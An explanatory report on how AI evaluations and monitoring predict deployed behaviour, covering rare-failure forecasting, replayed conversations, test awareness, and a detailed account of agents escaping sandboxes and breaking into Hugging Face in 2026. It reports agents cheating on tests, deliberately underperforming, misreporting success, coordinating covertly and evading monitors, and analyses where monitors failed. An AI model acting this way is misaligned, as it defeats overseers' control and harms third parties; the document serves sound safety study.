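A change in the profile can raise the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent fails in 0.01% of coding tasks and 0.5% of accounting tasks, and 90% of its work is coding (all invented figures). Its overall failure rate is

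0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.059%.

If the developer then signs up accounting firms and accounting grows to half of the work, the rate rises to 0.255%, more than four times what it was. Tests drawn from the old mix would have been accurate when the testers ran them.

New tools change a system's profile faster than testers can keep up. An agent with 50 tools has 1,225 possible pairs of tools and 19,600 possible sets of three, even ignoring the order in which it uses them. Several agents working in the same environment can also produce situations that don't arise in tests of one agent. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which agents that couldn't find some files began using an internal code repository as a message board to leave requests for other agents.

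Small differences in wording can matter as much as new tools. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the small model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. With the rewording, out of 25, that was most likely to get a harmful answer, the chance was 19%. People who want a harmful answer will keep rewording until they get one, and once somebody posts a successful version online, an extremely rare prompt can become common.

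Many evaluation suites deliberately use difficult or dangerous cases instead of matching the mix of cases that arise in use, so a 3% failure rate on such a suite doesn't predict a 3% failure rate in use. Some tests also examine a different system from the one people use. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that asking a bare language model what it would do in hypothetical scenarios may be a poor way to assess agents. The model in such a test has none of the tools it would have as an agent.

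Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Researchers have since found ways to discover some of them earlier.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Testers can learn more from a prompt by estimating how often it produces bad answers than by checking a single answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If that probability is 2%, the model will usually pass a single test, but the estimate shows that it is fairly close to failing.

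The researchers found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. In their formula, the natural logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which that factor is one half:

| Number of prompts | Natural logarithm of the highest probability | Highest probability |
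|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | −2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | −1 | 37% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures. But from the first two rows, the tester could forecast that a service receiving 100,000 prompts will get one that produces a failure more than a third of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

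They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with sampled answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

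An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is still useful when no other estimate exists. But the longest forecasts covered samples about 1,000 times larger than the original, and forecasts for a service that answers billions of prompts would have to extrapolate much further. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that mix changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

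Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collected answers from the altered model, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. Suppose 20 of 100 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's rate of harmful answers is then about 20% ÷ 1,000, or 0.02%, so sampling it directly would take about 5,000 answers to find a single case. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

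Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this requirement by approaching the rare event in stages. They keep the prompts with the most extreme responses, generate similar ones, and repeat. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth, and 20% of the prompts in the last group produce the target behaviour, its overall probability is

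0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02%.

They applied this to ten open-weight models, and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. The behaviours tested, such as extremely long answers, were fairly harmless. The method can measure very rare events, but a mathematical procedure generated the prompts, and no real user sends that mix. The probabilities are therefore useful for comparing models but, as the researchers stress, do not estimate how often the behaviours occur in real use.

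### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI bases its tests on the operational profile. Its researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, delete the last answer and have the unreleased model write a new one. They use AI graders to count how often the new answers break particular rules, and an automated audit to look for kinds of misconduct that nobody has listed. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with their forecasts.

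In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before looking at the results, though they had revised them after the model's release. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true number is 10.

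The replays were most useful when behaviour changed between models. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. For GPT-5.4, though, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model.

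The largest forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it has searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. If they had reproduced the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5, which suggests that better engineering could remove much of the error.

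Replaying an agent's work is harder because the new model may issue commands that the old one never did, and running them on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI uses another AI model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When this simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, a model used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones did little better than guessing.

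The audit for new kinds of misconduct used a very large sample, but it could still miss rare behaviours. The researchers had about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4's live traffic, for which the rule of three would give a limit of 3 ÷ 700,000, or about 0.0004%. They claimed a limit of 0.00286%, nearly seven times as high, because they assumed that the audit would notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. At 10 million responses a day, a behaviour just under their limit would occur about 286 times a day. This limit also assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking, but that behaviour was relatively common.

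OpenAI says its replay method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The replays of ChatGPT also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and all traffic from other companies' software, so they show only part of how even OpenAI's own models behave.

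Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect large differences between models.

### Searching for failures

Developers can search deliberately for failures too rare to appear in a random sample. OpenAI does this through adversarial auditing, in which AI auditors use what they learn from each attempt to plan the next. According to the company's December article, the auditors have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. The company can then check whether its safeguards would have caught the same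 conduct.

One example proves that a model can fail in a certain way. It doesn't show how often the model will, because the auditor did not choose its attempts at random. Suppose an auditor makes 10,000 attempts and gets 40 failures. That 0.4% failure rate depends on how good the auditor is and how long it kept working on a promising line of attack. The situation it found might arise in one real session in 100 or in one in ten billion, and the search could look the same either way. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

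A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The rule of three requires randomly sampled sessions, so it doesn't apply to 10,000 variations on a few ideas. The auditor may have looked in the wrong places or given up too early. Researchers can check an auditor's skill by planting faults, such as the hidden objective in Anthropic's exercise. Redwood Research notes that such exercises have often gone well, but that one recent attempt failed to identify the altered model. It adds that it is unclear how far success carries over to real faults.

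OpenAI's article describes similar limits to monitoring real use. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, some are too serious to wait for, and safeguards that block an action keep the company from learning what the model would have done next.

Searching for failures can also help a developer better estimate how often they occur. Once an auditor has found a failure, the developer can look for similar situations in stored conversations and count them. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the result for how rare such conversations are. This could measure failures that a random replay of the same size would miss. But they warn that it would not be enough if a new model's abilities lead to failures that old conversations don't trigger.

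## Whether behaviour in tests matches behaviour in use

The fifth premise of the argument for near-complete visibility is that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. If it doesn't, even a suite with enough tests isn't useful. The International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared by more than a hundred experts with support from over 30 countries and international bodies, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, summarises this finding and gives two ways the failure can happen: models produce inflated results, or the test setting differs from the real world.

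The grading software may have worked correctly in both cases. Readers can still draw a false conclusion about the model from an accurate count of passes and failures.

### Tests that measure something else

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and passes if its repair gets through automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

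That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that repaired every fault correctly, but never in the way the faulty checks required, would score only 83.6%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorised the original repair can pass a check that rejects every other correct one, so a higher score near the top of the scale may reflect more memorisation rather than better programming.

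The audit could not show how common faulty checks were in the other 362 problems, because OpenAI had picked the 138 for their high failure rate. It was also poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, a check that accepts poor work, since models tend to pass those problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed. Evidence that a model saw a problem in training also doesn't show how many points this added to its score.

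Many safety tests report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. According to Business Standard, a paper that Anthropic published on November 13, 2026 argues that this rate can be a poor guide to safety. A model that refused every question about suicide would score very well, but it would also turn away a person in distress who needed a sympathetic answer and directions to human help.

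The paper also criticises tests that consist of a single prompt. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question may look harmless, and a model that would refuse an open request for help with a scam may answer all of them. Anthropic therefore has another AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says, and it fails the tested model if any answer in the conversation is inappropriate. This is a much stricter standard. If a model gives a bad answer 1% of the time (an invented rate) and its answers are independent, it will fail

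1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of ten-answer conversations. Both percentages describe the same model, and a reader who took the 1% for the share of conversations that go wrong would be out by a factor of nearly ten.

AI models often grade the answers, which is another reason a score may not measure what its name suggests. According to the paper, these graders may favour longer answers and models from their own developer. They may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even when harmful information follows. Training a model against such a grader could make it add more warnings without making it safer.

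### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a different harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context window.

Both figures are correct. The standard harness treats all developers' models alike, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with its rivals. The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with its developer's software around it. Neither figure measures what the model will do in a harness written by a customer.

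Scoring rules can matter even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for example by getting into a hidden test set and taking the answers. According to Vaughan (2026), in *When Your Model Games Its Own Tests*, METR found a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Another way of treating the cheating gave about 71 hours. METR did not consider the result a robust measurement.

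The spread is so wide because of how the horizon is calculated. METR fits a curve showing success falling as tasks get longer, and finds where it crosses 50%. If the curve falls slowly, a modest change in what counts as success moves that point a long way. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. Suppose success fell by 5 percentage points with each doubling of task length (an invented slope). Counting 23% of the attempts as successes instead of failures would then be enough to produce the whole difference.

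The lower figure can understate a model's ability because it counts every attempt that involved cheating as a failure, even though the model might have been able to do the task properly. The higher figure measures how often the model obtains an accepted answer by any means, which may be what a security team wants to know.

Refusals raise the same difficulty. AISI tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that read only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. But the 45% leaves out the runs in which the model refused, and those made up 64% of the total. As a share of all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about

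0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%.

The 16% is how often the escape happened in this test. The 45% is more useful to someone who worries that a model will stop refusing. Mythos 5.2's lead over the earlier models could also be quite different if measured over all runs, depending on how often those models refused.

### Low scores and missing abilities

Developers and governments also use tests to establish that a model can't do something dangerous. Passing a test fairly proves that the model has the ability, but failing proves only that it didn't show the ability in that harness, with those instructions and that budget. A capable model can look weak if evaluators do a poor job of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability.

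Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agents' logs and compared their findings with reports by evaluation organisations. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying a missing tool often improved results by over 10%. A scoring bug in one set of tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. In another benchmark, graders accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

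The researchers also closely examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. One measure counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five of its attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made frontier agents' results on this measure nearly 50% too low. Requiring five successes magnifies the effect of small faults in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the simulated customer gives wrong information in one attempt out of five. Even a perfect agent would then succeed in all five attempts only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time.

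Test results also depend on how many tokens an agent is allowed to use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of hacking tests in which agents' performance rose by a similar amount each time their token allowance was multiplied. For example, an agent that solves 30% of tasks with one million tokens and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase would solve 50% with 100 million, but a tester who could afford only one million would report 30%. This is a practical worry, because Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with rising computing costs and the pace of new models.

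METR, however, treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, because agents had rarely done as well in real situations as in benchmarks. That is reasonable if the tests are tidier than real work, the testers got the model to perform close to its best, and the model was not holding back. METR's key assumptions included OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

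In one test that Kirgis and colleagues mention, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should give wrong answers on purpose. Astra covertly underperformed on safety research during ordinary work, without any test to provoke it.

In December 2025, AISI published a paper on ten methods for detecting such underperformance. One team altered several models, some of them to underperform in certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Brief training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been made to underperform, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been. This matters less to a developer that only wants to know how capable its model is, because the higher score is more informative whatever the reason for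 the lower one.

### Models that recognise a test

BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Some of the test's answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and online code discussions, where a model may come across them by accident. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model instead recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its correct answers were not evidence that it could search.

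The traditional worry about tests of conduct is that a model behaves well because it knows someone is checking. Experiments from 2025 supported this. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a model's reasoning about being evaluated caused it to take fewer covert actions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a FAR.AI talk, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This is causal evidence, though suppressing a pattern may change more about a model than its suspicion.

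Later findings were less uniform. According to the same essay, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. It took more unethical actions when it interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise, and in one case it reasoned that the solution to the puzzle was to blackmail somebody. How the model interpreted the test's purpose seemed to affect its behaviour more than whether it recognised the scenario as a test.

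### OpenAI's comparison of tests and real use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behave in a safety test and in real use. The test checks whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task, and the real episodes are similar decisions in anonymised records of Codex sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a suspicion of being tested appeared in the written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real episodes.

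All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They should have done better if suspicion made models behave well.

The most likely explanation is that the model misidentified the purpose of the test in many attempts. Agents also have to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or file. A warning in a file can look similar to these instructions. If a model's reasoning treats the test as one of prompt injection, the model may ignore the warning as the way to pass. The success rate was 46.1% overall, 61.3% for attempts whose reasoning identified the right purpose, and 22.8% for those whose reasoning guessed prompt injection.

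These percentages alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a clearly worded warning might make the test's purpose easier to guess and also be easier to follow. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told agents about the test. Success rose substantially when they named the right purpose and fell when they named the wrong one. Telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference.

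The last result needs some care, because most attempts already contained a suspicion. Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of attempts and in 15% of real episodes, and succeeds 20 points less often in the test. If suspicion alone caused the gap, it would have to lower success by

20 ÷ (0.70 − 0.15) ≈ 36 points

each time it arose. But telling the model that it is in a test can create suspicion only in the remaining 30% of attempts, so overall success would fall by only about 11 points. A small experiment could miss an effect of that size. The results for the named purposes are therefore stronger evidence than the absence of an effect from the bare announcement.

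A model's written suspicion that it is being tested also does not show that it changed its behaviour, since it may have acted the same way anyway. It may also change its behaviour without mentioning a test. Difficult tasks may produce both suspicion and failure. In an online discussion of the replay method that Williams and colleagues developed, one participant said that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, which also happens in real work.

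The rate of suspicion in real episodes may be the more worrying figure. If a model sees up to 23.5% of its real tasks as possible tests, it may behave in those tasks as it does in tests, but with real files. A model that treats a scenario as a game with no victims could treat someone's real accounts the same way.

OpenAI describes the same study in terms of "metagaming", which means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. Models that did this often respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made the models look worse than they were on this one kind of conduct, which is a safer error than the reverse. Metagaming could also make a model look better than it is in a test whose purpose is easy to guess.

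Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models is a small sample. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still helpful for ranking them. It was much less helpful for predicting how often a model would succeed in use. The gaps between test and use ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so a model that scores 46% in the test could succeed anywhere from 56% to 83% of the time in use.

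### Conduct that changes under observation

Some newer models seem to respond more strongly to a mere mention of testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of two Anthropic models in a honeypot, a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

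This result differs from Hsu and Arnesen's, but the two experiments aren't equivalent. A line that mentions a benchmark of behaviour also reveals what the test measures, so it resembles their announcement of a test with its correct purpose as much as their announcement of a test with no purpose given. The researcher did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and later withdrew a stronger title.

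Fable 5.2 did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. The researcher concluded that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, although it cheated only about a third as often across a larger set of honeypots. A developer that looked only at the honeypots would have concluded that Fable 5.2 was much more honest.

In December 2026, AISI reported that models sometimes performed differently depending on whether they were being monitored, and gave Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example from its pre-release tests. This affects evidence from monitoring as well as from tests. If a model behaves differently under a monitor, months of monitored use without problems are a poor basis for predicting what it would do in traffic that no monitor reads.

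Counting how often a model says it suspects a test can't establish how aware it is of being tested. Vaughan notes that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 mentioned being evaluated less often than GPT-5.5 did, which raised the concern that GPT-5.6 had learned not to mention it. According to OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Either change could reflect a difference in the models' awareness or in how readily they express it.

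METR (2026) wrote in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection. This concern has some basis, since the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included an attempt to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. But a model that really behaved better would also show fewer undesirable tendencies, just as it would trigger fewer of a monitor's flags.

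### More realistic tests

One remedy is to remove the signs that reveal a test. OpenAI says that more capable models notice inconsistent tool replies, invented data and obstacles that seem deliberately placed. Later models may therefore recognise a test environment that earlier ones did not. Even replays of real conversations can contain such signs when another model simulates the tools.

Developers can also build tests from failures they have seen. OpenAI did this after pausing its long-running model, and found that improving the model's results on the tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This is direct evidence for the fifth premise, though it comes from the company itself and concerns kinds of failure it already knew about.

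Better engineering may not make tests realistic enough to reveal every kind of misbehaviour. For example, a model could be disposed to misbehave only when it was 99% sure that a situation was real. It would behave well in a test that left it completely unsure, and in real situations that were equally ambiguous. But real use sometimes includes strong evidence that it is real, such as a reply from a well-known outside service or a news event from that morning. Testers can remove signs that a test is artificial more easily than they can add convincing signs that it is real, especially if the action they are testing would do harm.

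### Reading the transcripts behind the scores

Evaluators can also read transcripts to see how a model got its result. Kirgis and colleagues argue that recording only a pass or fail discards most of the evidence. Transcripts have shown agents looking up a future version of the code that already contained the repair, or altering the evaluation software so that it reported success. Evaluators can also use transcripts to distinguish failures that receive the same score, such as making a small typing error in the code and deleting a whole branch of a project.

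Test scores can miss differences in a model's reasoning. In one run, o3 considered underperforming on purpose but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had not considered this.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) analysed 8,600 real sessions of coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for reading transcripts. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and evaded monitoring in about the same share. In one session, an agent reported in its closing message that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't get to work, so a user who read only that message would have thought the task had succeeded.

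Readers of transcripts can also be fooled. In the Fable 5.2 experiment, a grader marked some runs as cheating, and the researcher at first suspected a bug in the grader because the model's account seemed so honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had described. Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that reading logs is enough. It has the same weaknesses as any other monitoring, so the 2% covers only the misconduct that Zhang's analysis recognised.

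### Comparing forecasts with later conduct

A developer can test the fifth premise by recording what its evaluations predict before release and measuring what happens afterwards. OpenAI did this with its replays of ChatGPT conversations, and Hsu and Arnesen say that the company is starting to track the gap between safety tests and real use. The comparison can reveal an error whatever caused it, because the forecast should be wrong if a test measured the wrong thing, ran in an unusual harness or was recognisable to the model as a test.

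The gap between one model's results in tests and in use is only a partial guide to the next model's gap. Among the six models in OpenAI's study, the gaps differed by up to 27 points, so a developer who used one model's gap to correct another's test score could be wrong by that much. Developers also can't measure the gap until the model is in use, which is too late to prevent the first failures.

Outsiders can seldom compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use because developers usually can't share users' private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a partial remedy. Transluce staff would work at OpenAI's offices for six weeks, review how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed graders, and report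 to the company and the public.

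## From alert to response in the incidents of 2026

The last premise of the argument for near-complete visibility is that the people responsible act on alerts in time. Even when a monitor flags the right event, the person who receives the alert may still misjudge it or lack the means to stop the system. The best documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day, describing what they had learned during six days at OpenAI.

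### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The agents got out of their sandboxes by exploiting flaws in a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used this service to communicate, although OpenAI meant them to work in isolation. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note on the service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

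Around May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The technical report doesn't identify the team or record whom the team told.

On June 26, agents in an evaluation gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connection points to find an open one. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

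The agents continued for another week, until their heavy use crashed the service late on July 4. After an alert on July 5, responders found an unauthorised user account and add-on programs that could run commands, which showed that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, and they set up a new message board later that day.

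From July 11 to 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. Neither report describes anyone at OpenAI ending the intrusion on purpose.

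Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were by then taking over parts of the research infrastructure. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's package service in its own evidence. OpenAI announced the connection on July 21.

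OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents. An early press account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, put the delay at a week or more, counting from July 9. The delay was 55 days if we count from the day a team at OpenAI first saw the message board.

### Why the warnings did not stop the agents

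Some activity raised no alert because no monitor was reading the relevant records. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding, the work its 99.9% coverage figure refers to, and not on research workloads such as training runs and evaluations. The agents' reasoning was easy to interpret. When one found the board, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI also found that models reasoned very explicitly about trying to deceive the software that graded them. An AI reviewer connected to these workloads would probably have flagged much of this text.

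The security tool that did raise alerts monitored network and account activity, so it could detect a port sweep but not hundreds of agents planning together. OpenAI has since been adding sensors to the machines themselves and setting a common minimum level of monitoring across its research environments, which suggests that both were lacking before. Many workloads also shared one credential for the package service, so it would have been hard to tell from the service's records which agent had done what.

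Staff received other alerts but misjudged them. The alert of June 27 is the clearest example, because it was correct and responders quickly found its cause. OpenAI hasn't explained in its report why responders let the evaluation continue. A likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Once responders knew the activity came from a test, they may have assumed that an agent probing a network was doing its task and that the alert was harmless, even though the agents were attacking systems outside the test.

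On July 5, OpenAI responded more forcefully but treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. It closed the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests on a rebuilt version of the same service, where the agents found a different flaw. By then, the models themselves had changed. OpenAI has said that the first message board emerged while it was training several new research models in May and June. One of these models later drove most of the attack. After the rebuild, its agents, which had trained while the board was available, worked out a new way to leave messages.

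OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded models for using tools and routes they weren't supposed to use. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the rate of more serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply as training went on. Repairing the package service did not undo any behaviour the models had learned this way. A missed warning can therefore do more damage during training than after it, because the model may be learning the behaviour until someone responds.

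When OpenAI's incident response leaders dealt with the crash on July 5 and 6, they didn't know about the message board or how important the agents' communication was. But one team had seen the board in May, and the responders of June 27 had identified it a week before the crash. If the leaders had known about these earlier findings, they could have recognised the takeover as the third sign of the same problem.

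The test results held a further clue. In OpenAI's evaluations, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's own developers had estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents that got an impossible task tended to keep looking for some other way to pass. The 198 tasks were 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about

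(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. On a dashboard, 198 failures simply lower the model's score. Someone who had looked at what agents did during those failures would have had a good idea of where to expect trouble.

Three missed warnings in one case don't show that OpenAI's staff usually miss them. Suppose, for illustration, that each warning independently had a 50% chance of leading someone to stop the agents. All three would still fail one time in eight, and outsiders would hear mostly about those cases. But these failures were probably not independent. OpenAI's explanation is that misconduct by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams. If no team regards unauthorised cooperation between agents as its problem, a second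 or third warning may not help much.

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, concluded that OpenAI had missed multiple chances to spot the activity. OpenAI partly concedes this, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Whether the present monitors would have prevented it

OpenAI said in August that the monitors it had deployed since the incident would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When it later replayed the attack to an expanded set of monitors, they raised an alert shortly after the agents escaped, which was more than 30 hours before the breach according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

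OpenAI's timeline makes this 30-hour interval plausible. Hugging Face's systems first exposed internal information at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and an agent had broken out of its sandbox and reached the internet on the night of July 9, about when the interval would have begun (22:38). But the timeline also shows agents reaching the internet at 00:06 on July 8, about 76 hours before the breach, so the replay's interval seems to start from the later escape. An alert about the earlier escape would have given staff more than twice as long to respond, and an alert about the message board in May would have given them weeks.

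The claim is also a hindsight judgement, since OpenAI had improved its monitors with this incident in mind. It doesn't establish how many false alarms the monitors would have raised alongside the real alert that week, when tens of thousands of agents were running.

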